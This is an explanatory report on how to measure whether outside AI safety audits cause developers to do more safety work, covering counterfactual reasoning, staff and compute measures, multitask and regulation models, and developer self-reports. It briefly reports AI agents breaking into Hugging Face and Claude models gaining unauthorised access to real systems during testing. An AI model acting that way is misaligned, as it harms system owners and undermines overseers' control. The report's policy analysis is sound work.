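# Measuring whether AI safety audits cause additional safety work at developers

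## What does it mean for an audit to cause safety work?

An AI safety audit is an assessment of an AI developer's systems or safety practices by an outside party. Developers volunteer for some audits and commission others, and Illinois will require them from 2028. One benefit supporters expect is that developers will do more to prevent harm when outsiders examine their work. But developers also have their own reasons to work on safety, such as keeping customers and avoiding embarrassing failures, so they would have done some of the work that follows an audit anyway. Measuring what an audit caused requires separating that work from the work the audit prompted.

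In 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done since, for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). They reported more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and more watermarking of AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani, society lead at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reviewed the replies. In the magazine's paraphrase, he thought it unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have implemented these measures anyway. The commitments were promises rather than audits, but the same objection applies to audits.

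### Who audits AI developers

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by voluntary agreement with the developers, in some cases before release. Non-profit evaluators do much of the remaining work. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which says it takes no funding from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents running inside the companies. By October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research,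 Transluce and Goodfire. Commercial firms also test models, including Accenture's AI business, Faculty, which Anthropic pays to test its models. Anthropic and Accenture are each expected to invest $1 billion or more over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

At the end of 2026, no developer is legally required to hire an auditor yet. In July, Illinois became the first US state to mandate auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but the requirement doesn't take effect until 1 January 2028. California will register auditors and set standards for their independence, but it won't require developers to obtain audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that an audit can still help a company limit its legal liability. California's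 position may change, because in November an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper proposes giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. For measuring effort, the records and interviews matter more than the model, because testing a model can show how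 it behaves but reveals little about how many people worked on making it safe or when they started.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, and auditors' access has stayed uneven since. The biology evaluator SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors OpenAI signed in November seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. The word "audit" covers both a four-day test of one model and a team of six with desks at the developer, and there is little reason to expect both to have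 the same effect on safety work.

### Additionality and the counterfactual

Let E stand for a developer's safety effort over some period: the staff time, computing power, money and attention it spends on reducing harm from its AI systems. Write E(1) for its effort if the audit takes place, and E(0) for its effort over the same period if the audit does not. E(0) is the counterfactual. Additionality is the difference between the two:

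Additionality = E(1) − E(0)

The result can be negative, for instance if a clean report persuades managers that they can cut the safety budget.

In any given quarter, a developer either undergoes the audit or does not. If it does, an outsider with enough access could in principle measure E(1), its safety effort with the audit. Nobody could measure E(0), the effort it would have made without the audit, even with better records, because that situation never occurred. Researchers have to estimate E(0) from something they can observe, such as the developer's earlier plans, its effort before the audit, or the effort of unaudited developers, and any of these can give a misleading estimate.

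The previous year's effort would have been a seriously wrong estimate of E(0), the effort made without an audit, for OpenAI in 2026. Its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, which gave the company strong reasons to spend more on safety whether or not anyone audited it. Reuters noted in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI was already expanding its internal monitoring system when METR and the non-profit Redwood Research tested it that summer.

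Observers can also agree on the facts but disagree about E(0). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described OpenAI's November agreements as forced by political pressure, and pointed to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that OpenAI and five other companies had signed in September. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the same agreements as something OpenAI did "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". They disagree about what OpenAI would have done without the accord, which the text of the agreements does not show.

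### A worked example

Suppose a developer logs 20 staff-months of work in the six months after an audit and attributes all of it to the audit. Suppose also, unrealistically, that an observer knows what the developer would have done without the audit. The observer could then divide the 20 staff-months as follows.

| Work in the log | Staff-months | What would have happened without the audit | Extra effort in the period | Extra effort in the long run |
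|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned work | 6 | The same work in the same period | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 5 | The same work in a later period | 5 | 0 |
| Displacement | 4 | The same staff on other safety projects | 0 | 0 |
| Relabelled product work | 2 | The same work under a product heading | 0 | 0 |
| New work | 3 | Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | | 8 | 3 |

Planned work is safety work the developer would have done in the same period anyway. Acceleration is planned work that the developer does earlier because of the audit, so it adds effort now and removes it later. Induced work is safety work the developer would not have done at all without the audit. The 3 new staff-months are induced work. The 4 staff-months of displacement also went to tasks that the audit prompted, but the developer took them from other safety projects, so the total amount of safety work did not change.

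Let R be the developer's safety effort outside the log, excluding the projects that lost staff. With the audit, effort in the period is R + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3, or R + 18. The 2 relabelled staff-months are not counted because they were never safety work. Without the audit, effort would have been R + 6 + 4, or R + 10, since the 4 displaced staff-months would have gone to other safety projects. Additionality in the period is therefore 8. In the later period, the developer does 5 fewer staff-months of safety work than it otherwise would have, because that work is already complete. Additionality in that period is −5, so the total over both periods is 3.

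The long-run figure depends on an assumption about what staff do with the time that acceleration frees up. If they move to product work, the figure is 3. If managers keep them on safety and they start projects that nobody would otherwise have begun, it could be as high as 8. Acceleration still has value when its long-run sum is zero, because a safeguard that arrives before a model's release protects people it would have missed if it had arrived half a year later.

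A real log would record who worked on what and for how long, but it wouldn't sort the work into these five rows, because four of them depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the audit. Even identifying the relabelled product work requires someone to check what the work was, not just its heading. A roadmap from before the audit helps, but it can't settle what would have happened, because companies often drop projects from roadmaps. If the developer would have cancelled its 6 staff-months of "planned" work to meet a launch date, and kept the project only because auditors were coming, then those 6 count as induced work and additionality in the period rises from 8 to 14 staff-months.

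### Compliance, effort and safety

Public discussion often conflates three separate questions: whether an audit changed a developer's effort, whether the developer complies with its obligations, and whether its systems became safer.

An auditor judges compliance by comparing a developer's conduct with a standard. The Illinois audits will do this. According to the Korea Times column *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an outside party must examine each year whether the company did what its safety plan said. Wang, Huang and colleagues also measured compliance when they scored 16 companies on the White House commitments and found an average of 54%. Regulators need this information to enforce the law, and customers and insurers need it to know whether promised safeguards exist. Judging compliance doesn't require estimating what the developer would have done without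 the audit, so the result doesn't show whether the audit caused any safety work. A developer that would have followed its safety plan anyway passes even though the audit's additionality is zero, and one that doubled its safety staff because of the audit may still fail.

Additionality matters most to the people who decide whether and where audits should happen, including the Californian legislators who take up the panel's November recommendations and the donors who fund non-profit evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. If a team spends months at a developer that would have done the same safety work anyway, it can't spend that time auditing another developer. The audit may still be worthwhile because it can inform the public, but it should not count as a success in raising the developer's effort.

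Bommasani also commented on safety itself in 2024, when he wanted specifics on how companies' measures reduced risks to children. Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had said that they were working on those risks with Thorn, a non-profit. He told MIT Technology Review that it should become clear that "those things are having the desired effect". Users and the wider public, who bear the harm when safeguards fail, most need to know whether the measures reduce risk, and additionality is a poor substitute for that information. The 3 new staff-months in the example might go entirely into documents for the auditor and reduce no risk. The 4 displaced staff-months add nothing to total effort, but they would make the system safer if they were moved from a trivial project to a dangerous flaw, and less safe if they were moved the other way. The effect on safety is also the hardest of these things to measure,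 because evaluators doubt how far test results carry over to a model in ordinary use.

### Routes from an audit to safety effort

An audit could change a developer's safety effort through new information, publicity, legal penalties, or support for the developer's own safety staff. Separating these routes matters because each should produce a different pattern in the data, and researchers who look for the wrong pattern may miss a real effect.

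An audit can cause safety work most directly by giving the developer new information. Auditors find a flaw that the developer did not know about, and the developer fixes it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such case, in which CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. If new information drives the response, safety effort should rise after the auditors deliver their finding, even if the finding stays confidential, and should concentrate on the flaw they found. An audit that finds nothing new should leave effort roughly unchanged.

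A developer that worries about its reputation will respond to what the public learns. Its safety work should follow publication dates, favour problems that outsiders can understand, and be weaker where the developer controls what is published. Reuters reported that Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators need its approval to publish, while those in the two higher tiers do not but must accept redactions, which they can challenge in public. A simple comparison between tiers would mislead about the effect of publicity, because evaluators in the higher tiers also see more and are more likely to find something new. Evaluators may also soften their own reports. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters.

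Developers know in advance when legal penalties will take effect. The Illinois governor signed the state's law in July 2026; it takes effect in January 2027, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of the audit requirement. A developer that fears a penalty has reason to act before the first auditor arrives, a response known as anticipation, but little reason to do more once it complies with the text of the law. One would therefore expect effort to rise before the legal dates, at the large developers the law covers, and on the subjects it names, which include cybersecurity and the assessment of catastrophic risk according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest that the prospect of independent review may similarly encourage developers to invest in safeguards earlier, though they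 present this as a possibility, not a measured effect. If they are right, a study that measures change only from the day the auditors arrive will count part of the response as ordinary prior effort and understate the audit's effect.

An audit can cause safety work by strengthening the developer's own safety staff, and this route is the hardest to see from outside. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. Such a team may already know what is wrong but lack the standing to get it fixed, and an outside report that supports its view can help it get staff or computing power. The extra effort would then probably go to projects the team had proposed before the audit. In the records, these projects look very much like planned work because the proposals predate the audit, so the useful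 evidence is whether managers had approved a budget for them before the audit.

This route also works better when employees can speak to auditors. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo Research's assessors without prior approval, Apollo's terms require the assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, audits at OpenAI could still increase safety work through publicity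 or the threat of a penalty, but they would do less to strengthen the staff who already know where the problems are.

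## What counts as safety work, and how is the total measured?

Estimating additionality requires a measure of a developer's total safety effort, which developers rarely publish. The public figures are of four kinds: inputs such as staff, computing power and budget; activities such as evaluations run and days of testing; outputs such as fixes, papers and published policies; and results such as error rates and incidents. Only inputs measure effort itself. Outsiders can see more of the other three, which also help show whether the effort achieved anything, but a developer can improve any of them without doing more to prevent harm.

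### Inputs

Most of the data on inputs is in the developer's payroll, project-tracking software and records of how computing power is allocated. Outsiders learn about inputs from announcements, job adverts and former employees.

Even a seemingly simple input like computing power is hard to check. For example, in July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (compute is the computing power needed to train and run models). Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to that amount. His half-dozen sources said OpenAI reassessed the team's budget every quarter and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between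 reviews. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but the shortage is fairly well supported because Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because there was no agreed way to measure the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, a share of 1–2% in 2024 was on schedule, and nobody could have called the promise broken before 2027.

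OpenAI also committed the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, whereas the sources described what one team received. OpenAI could therefore have argued that chips used elsewhere in the company counted towards the 20%. The age of the hardware matters too, because the oldest 1% of a company's chips provides less than 1% of its computing power. An auditor could have settled most of these questions from the quarterly allocation records if OpenAI had first defined the unit, the base, the period and the teams included.

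Staff numbers need the same care. On 31 August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic said in the post that it was seconding 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. Because the engineers came from product work, the move could be an addition to safety effort rather than a transfer from other safety projects.

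The amount of work depends on how long the engineers stay and how much of their time they give. Full-time work by 150 people comes to 450 staff-months over three months and 1,800 over a year. If they spend half their time on their old products, both figures halve. Some may already have worked on the security of those products, in which case only their extra hours count. A developer can raise its safety headcount by announcing a secondment that soon ends, or by counting vacancies as staff.

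### Activities

Activity measures count what a safety team or an auditor did, such as evaluations run, hours of red-teaming, or days an outside team spent with a model. Developer and auditor both keep records of their joint work, so a researcher can check one against the other, which is rarely possible with payroll data. But activity figures are easy to inflate. Once an evaluation is automated, running it another thousand times takes almost no staff time, and a developer that chooses its own tests can add some that its model is sure to pass.

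Counting audits is also a weak measure because audits differ so much in depth. SecureBio's brief test of Astra and METR's placement inside Anthropic would each count as one audit. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a game-theoretic model in which high-quality auditors pay for the tools and talent needed to detect unsafe development, while low-quality auditors detect nothing. Companies know which kind of auditor they face before they decide how careful to be, and some are careful only when the auditor is high-quality. Adding low-quality auditors to such a market would raise the number of audits without changing any company's conduct.

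Counting the problems that auditors find doesn't solve this. A low-quality auditor can't detect any, but a high-quality auditor may also find none because the company knew who was coming and behaved safely. The model depends on companies being able to judge an auditor's quality in advance, which seems plausible for a developer that negotiates the auditor's access itself.

### Outputs

Papers are the easiest output to count. Companies publish them under their own names, so anyone can tally safety papers by company without the developers' cooperation. But the tally excludes unpublished research, so two developers that do the same amount of research will score differently if one keeps its results internal.

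The number of safety papers a developer publishes can be a poor measure of the resources it puts into safety work. In December 2023, the Superalignment team released a paper on experiments in getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. Kahn reports that a lack of computing power was holding back the team's more ambitious ideas, and that the shortage had worsened since November. A count of papers would have recorded a success in the same months. Papers also come out well after the work behind them, so those published in the quarter after an audit mostly reflect earlier work. A developer can raise its count by splitting one project into two papers or by presenting product research as safety research. Policies take even less effort, since a few people can write one in weeks, and publishing a policy doesn't show that anyone follows it.

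Fixes are more closely connected to harm. Developers and auditors usually hold the data on fixes to AI models, but software security has a public register of flaws, which illustrates what people can and cannot learn from such data. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used it to study Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access, from April 2026, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Disclosed flaws at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. In a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, which covered a shorter period, the rise was closer to 40% and less certain.

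These are counts of disclosures, which depend on what a firm finds, can confirm and decides to publish. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Disclosures could also overstate the increase in repairs after an audit, because a developer that used to repair flaws quietly and now announces each repair will appear to be fixing more.

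Mosk tested for one version of this problem, in which firms release a backlog of old findings. Firms reserve an identifier for a flaw, typically once they have confirmed it, and publish the record later, so flaws from a backlog would have long waits between the two dates. The median wait at the Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests new discoveries. However, a firm that reserves the identifier only when its fix is ready will also have a short wait, even if the flaw is old. An auditor could run a similar test on a developer's fixes by comparing the date staff first logged each problem with the date they fixed it.

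### Results

Error rates and incidents are the closest of the four to what the public cares about. Developers hold the logs that show how often a model misbehaves in use, while regulators, journalists and incident databases record the cases that become public. Error rates and incidents also depend on factors other than the developer's effort, including how many people use the model, what attackers try and how capable the model is.

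Incident counts can mislead as a measure of safety work, because a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, while one that looks less hard or narrows its definition of an incident will report an improvement. Automated databases add their own errors. *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the company's recruitment of 32 safety and security specialists. The monitor classed the story as an "AI hazard", although nobody had reported any harm, so a researcher who counted entries by company would have counted this hiring against Anthropic.

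Rates can mislead even when the counts are accurate. Mosk found that the share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. But the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The rate fell because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers had never exploited. An AI developer's rate of harmful replies would also fall if it added many users who only wanted help with spreadsheets.

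### Level against share

Suppose a developer's safety staff grows from 50 to 80 in a year while its total staff grows from 500 to 1,000. Its safety staff has grown by 60%, but their share of all staff has fallen from 10% to 8%. Both figures are accurate, but the developer will probably cite the growth and its critics will probably cite the falling share.

Additionality is an amount of work, so it is more natural to measure it by the number of safety staff than by their share of all staff. The share still matters because it suggests what the developer would have done without the audit. For example, a developer might grow from 500 to 1,000 staff while its safety team grows from 50 to 80. If it would have kept safety at 10% of staff without the audit, it would have had 100 safety staff, so it now has 20 fewer. If it would have left the team at 50, it now has 30 more. Choosing between these counterfactuals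 requires more than the staff figures. It depends on how the developer set its safety budget in earlier years and on whether the work grows with the company. A team that reviews every new product needs more people when there are more products, while a team studying one research problem may not.

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power, expressed as a share (a fifth) of what it had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power had since grown fivefold, the promised amount would have been 4% of the new total.

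### Work that serves both safety and the product

All of these figures depend on what counts as safety work, and much of the relevant work also serves the developer's commercial interests. Engineers who stop a model from giving false medical advice protect users and make the product easier to sell. Security staff who guard a model against theft protect the public from misuse and the company from losing its most valuable asset. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the new team's research as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and other risks. A total that includes the existing work would be much larger than one that covers only the new team's research.

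This gives a developer room to relabel work after an audit. In the earlier example of a rise from 50 to 80 safety staff, suppose that 40 people work purely on safety and another 60 do work that serves both purposes. Before the audit, the developer counts 10 of those 60 as safety staff, and afterwards it counts 40. Its reported total rises from 50 to 80 although nobody has changed what they do. This can happen without dishonesty, since the auditor's questions may have led managers to notice that the reliability team's work was already relevant to safety.

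Reorganisations can cause an equally misleading fall in safety headcount. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in 2024, it moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A headcount of safety teams would have dropped by about 25 that week, whether or not those researchers continued their projects.

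Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying tasks instead of teams or job titles, and by settling the classification before the audit begins. The same people should apply it to the periods before and after. Dual-purpose work will still cause arguments, which researchers can partly avoid by reporting a narrow total that excludes it and a wide one that includes it. In the example above, the narrow total stays at 40 and the wide one at 100, so the apparent rise disappears. If the narrow total is flat while the wide one grows, the developer has added work that also helps its products, which gives researchers more reason to suspect that it would have done that work without the audit.

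### Displacement and the multitask model

A developer can do more of the work that auditors examine by taking effort away from other work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in their 1991 multitask model. One party, the agent, divides its effort among several tasks and bears the burden of that effort. The other party, the principal, cannot observe the effort and bases rewards on a noisy signal of it for each task. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) illustrates the result with a car repair shop that pays its mechanics for completed repairs. Repairs are easier to count than honest diagnoses, so the mechanics start to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

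In the case of an audit, the developer is the agent, and the visible task is whatever the auditors examine. A stripped-down version with two tasks and no noise shows how the mechanism works. Let v be staff-months on visible safety work and h staff-months on hidden safety work. The developer chooses both to maximise

(b + w)v + bh − ½v² − ½h² − kvh

Here b is the developer's own benefit from each staff-month of safety work, and w is the extra reward that the audit attaches to visible work. The two squared terms make each additional month cost more than the last. Work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other when k is positive and lowers it when k is negative. The standard names for these cases are substitutes and complements, respectively (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026).

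Setting the marginal benefit of each task equal to its marginal cost gives

v = (b + w − kb) / (1 − k²)

h = (b − k(b + w)) / (1 − k²)

A larger w always raises visible work. It lowers hidden work if k is positive and raises it if k is negative. The table shows the effect of raising w from 0 to 3, with b set so that the developer always starts with 8 staff-months on each task.

| Case | Visible work | Hidden work | Total |
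|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit, in every case | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Substitutes (k = ½, b = 12) | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Substitutes, with staff fixed at 16 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Complements (k = −½, b = 4) | 12 | 10 | 22 |

Counting only the visible task gives a gain of 4 staff-months in both the second row and the last, but the true gain is 2 in one case and 6 in the other. With a fixed number of staff, visible work rises by 3 staff-months and the total doesn't change. Measuring only what the auditors examined can therefore overstate or understate additionality, depending on how the tasks relate.

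At an AI developer, visible and hidden work could be either substitutes or complements. They are substitutes when they need the same few specialists, which is likely in the months just after an audit, before the developer has had time to hire. They are complements when they share tools, such as a logging system built for the auditors that also helps the developer's own investigators. Over a year or two, the two kinds of work could become more complementary as new staff arrive and the tools stay in use.

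Some visible effort may have no safety value. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) separates productive effort from "window dressing", and a developer that rewrites its safety documents before an inspection may be window dressing. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that whoever sets a reward for measurable work should allow for its effect on work that nobody can measure, which may mean choosing a weaker reward. Heavier penalties for what auditors can see would increase w and, where the tasks are substitutes, draw more effort away from other work.

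### When a rule on one company reduces work at another

Displacement can also occur between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer whose product a second company, the specialist, adapts for a particular use. The developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. The two share revenue that grows with the final level. A regulator sets a minimum safety level that applies only to the specialist. The paper proves that, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that makes the final product less safe than it would be without regulation.

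A legal minimum for safety can make a product less safe, because the general developer can stop paying for safety once the law obliges the specialist to supply it. In the paper's numerical example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation and 0.49 when the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49. Solving the equations for that example with revenue split equally shows that each company contributes 0.25 without the rule. With it, the general developer contributes nothing and the specialist contributes all 0.49. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect, so safety can fall by as much as a quarter.

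Spending rises even though the product becomes slightly less safe. A company's cost in the example is the square of its contribution, so the specialist's spending rises from about 0.06 to 0.24 and the two companies' combined spending from about 0.13 to 0.24. An evaluator who measured safety budgets would report that the rule had nearly doubled the total, and one who looked only at the regulated company would report that its budget had almost quadrupled.

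The result depends on the assumptions that the companies invest one after the other, that costs rise with the square of the investment, that safety brings in revenue, and that the regulator enforces the minimum strictly. A minimum cannot backfire if it is at or above the unregulated level, and Laufer and colleagues show that suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and profits together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing specialists and bases the cost of accidents on how error rates fall with more training data. In that model, a minimum for either party raises investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to that model's simplified costs and lack of explicit competition and bargaining, though his own model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

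Because the two models' predictions conflict and there is no data to decide between them, backfiring is worth checking for but not expected. The warning applies least to laws like the one in Illinois, which requires audits of the large general-purpose developers. It applies more to rules for companies that build products on those developers' models. An evaluation of such rules should measure safety work at both the companies and the developers.

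### Measured movement of effort in Project Glasswing

Both of these arguments are theoretical. The Glasswing study did not examine audits, but it offers measured evidence that skilled people move when the returns to their work change. Besides the firms, Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers, mostly independent individuals who look for flaws in other companies' software and are often paid for each valid report. None had access to Mythos. Those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code were suddenly competing with in-house teams that had a much better tool, and could expect to find fewer flaws there.

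Mosk measured how much of each researcher's 2024 output concerned Glasswing code and tracked the researchers monthly from January 2025 to September 2026. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had not worked on it, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Researchers' chance of being active in a given month did not change, so they had moved to other code rather than left the field. If Mosk had counted only flaws in Glasswing code, the programme would have appeared to more than halve these specialists' work.

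The percentages exaggerate how much work moved. Before the launch, researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing code averaged 0.078 reports a month on that code and 0.020 elsewhere. Applying the estimates to those averages gives a loss of about 0.044 reports a month on Glasswing code and a gain of about 0.029 elsewhere, so the gain may not have made up for the loss. Mosk's separate estimate for total output is positive, but only weakly significant. Part of the fall may continue a trend that began in 2025. Reports also measure output, not hours worked, and a researcher who switches to less thoroughly searched code may find more flaws in the same time.

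Independent researchers also choose their own targets, whereas managers assign the work of an AI developer's safety staff. Displacement after an audit might be faster than in the Glasswing data, because one instruction can move a whole team, or it might not occur if managers protect existing projects. The study does show that specialists can shift within six months and that detecting the shift requires measuring the places they move to.

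### The smallest useful set of measures

To detect a change in total effort, an evaluator needs figures for all of a developer's safety work, including the parts the audit did not cover, and four data series would be enough.

| Measure | Where the records are | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-months on safety tasks, split into audited and other matters | Payroll and project records | Counting displaced work as new |
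| Computing power used on the same tasks, adjusted for the age of the hardware | Allocation ledger and usage logs | Counting promised resources as delivered |
| Spending on outside contractors and evaluators | Accounts | Missing work done off the payroll |
| Total staff and computing power of the company | Payroll and allocation ledger | Mistaking general growth for a higher priority |

The evaluator should define the tasks before the audit and report the narrow and wide totals separately. The series should start several quarters before the audit and run for at least a year after it to show any acceleration. Developers keep no direct record of attention, the fourth component of effort. Delayed launches and the minutes of senior meetings give some indication of it, but these cannot be added to staff-months.

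The table leaves out fixes, papers and incident rates because they don't measure effort. They can still help check a sample of the logged work. If project records list 30 staff-months of work on a safeguard, an auditor can ask to see the safeguard and test it.

If a developer will release only one series, the most useful is staff-months split between audited matters and other safety work. Suppose that work on audited matters rises from 60 staff-months a quarter to 90 while other safety work falls from 180 to 155. An evaluator who saw only the first figure would count a gain of 30 staff-months. With both figures, the evaluator can see that total safety work rose by 5 and ask how much of that the developer would have added without the audit.

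## How reliable are developers' own reports of their safety work?

Developers know more than anyone else about why they did a piece of safety work, so the simplest way to estimate what an audit caused is to ask them. Their answers are self-reports, meaning information about safety effort that no outsider has checked. Some self-reports mislead because the developer gains from a particular answer, and others because the developer leaves things out. Even a candid answer can be wrong, because developers may not know what they would have done without the audit.

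### Motives for misreporting

A developer that fixes a flaw after auditors report it has reasons to claim that the fix was already planned. If it admits that its staff had missed the flaw, customers may wonder what else they missed, and a lawyer may later quote the admission in court. The claim is also easy to make, because someone in a large company has usually raised most kinds of problem in some document. If the claim is false, the developer's report understates how much additional safety work the audit caused.

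The incentive reverses when legislators are considering compulsory audits. A mandate looks less necessary if voluntary audits already produce fixes, so a developer that opposes a mandate gains by crediting auditors for its fixes. OpenAI's 2025 post about the two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent may be entirely accurate, but OpenAI chose to publish that case, and it reflects well on voluntary testing. A developer can also respond to an audit with its own figures, as IBM did when it re-ran an audit itself.

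A developer's answer about whether an audit led to more safety work may depend on who in the company gives it. Safety staff who want the auditors back next year have a reason to credit them, while the manager of an existing project has a reason to say that it would have gone ahead without the audit.

Auditors also gain from claiming influence, because donors and clients prefer to pay for audits that change something. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, surveyed AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades them on safety. In its response, OpenAI listed six outside evaluators as having no governance ties to the company, but only three of them (CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR) as having no financial ties.

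An auditor's account is a poor check on a developer's when both prefer the same answer. If the developer wants to show that voluntary oversight works and the auditor wants to show results, both will tend to credit the audit with work the developer had already planned. A statement against the speaker's own interest, such as an auditor's admission that the developer already knew about most of the audit's findings, is better evidence.

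### Scores built from companies' own documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on their self-reports. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. A company earns a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, show that it did what the indicator describes. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis don't count. In the conference version, the average score is 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

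The abstract gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), but the results table gives 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies scoring zero but the table shows at 100%. Both averages are low, but they don't establish that companies guard their weights badly, because a zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves.

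High scores need the same caution. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing the origin of audio and images, but several earned full marks because they don't make models that produce either. The scores also depend on disclosure, so a company can raise its score by publishing more about work it already does.

The researchers also did not always agree with companies that said they were keeping their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues required sharing beyond what the public can see. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. These disputes are more about what the promises meant than about what the companies did. The wording was vague enough that the study's two scorers,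 working independently, agreed on only 76% of their 480 initial scores. If they had guessed at the average rate, they would have agreed about half the time.

Even perfectly accurate scores couldn't show that the commitments had an effect. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories and, unlike the transparency index, scored each company only once. They had no earlier scores or scores for non-signatories to compare with, so they couldn't estimate what the signatories would have done without the commitments.

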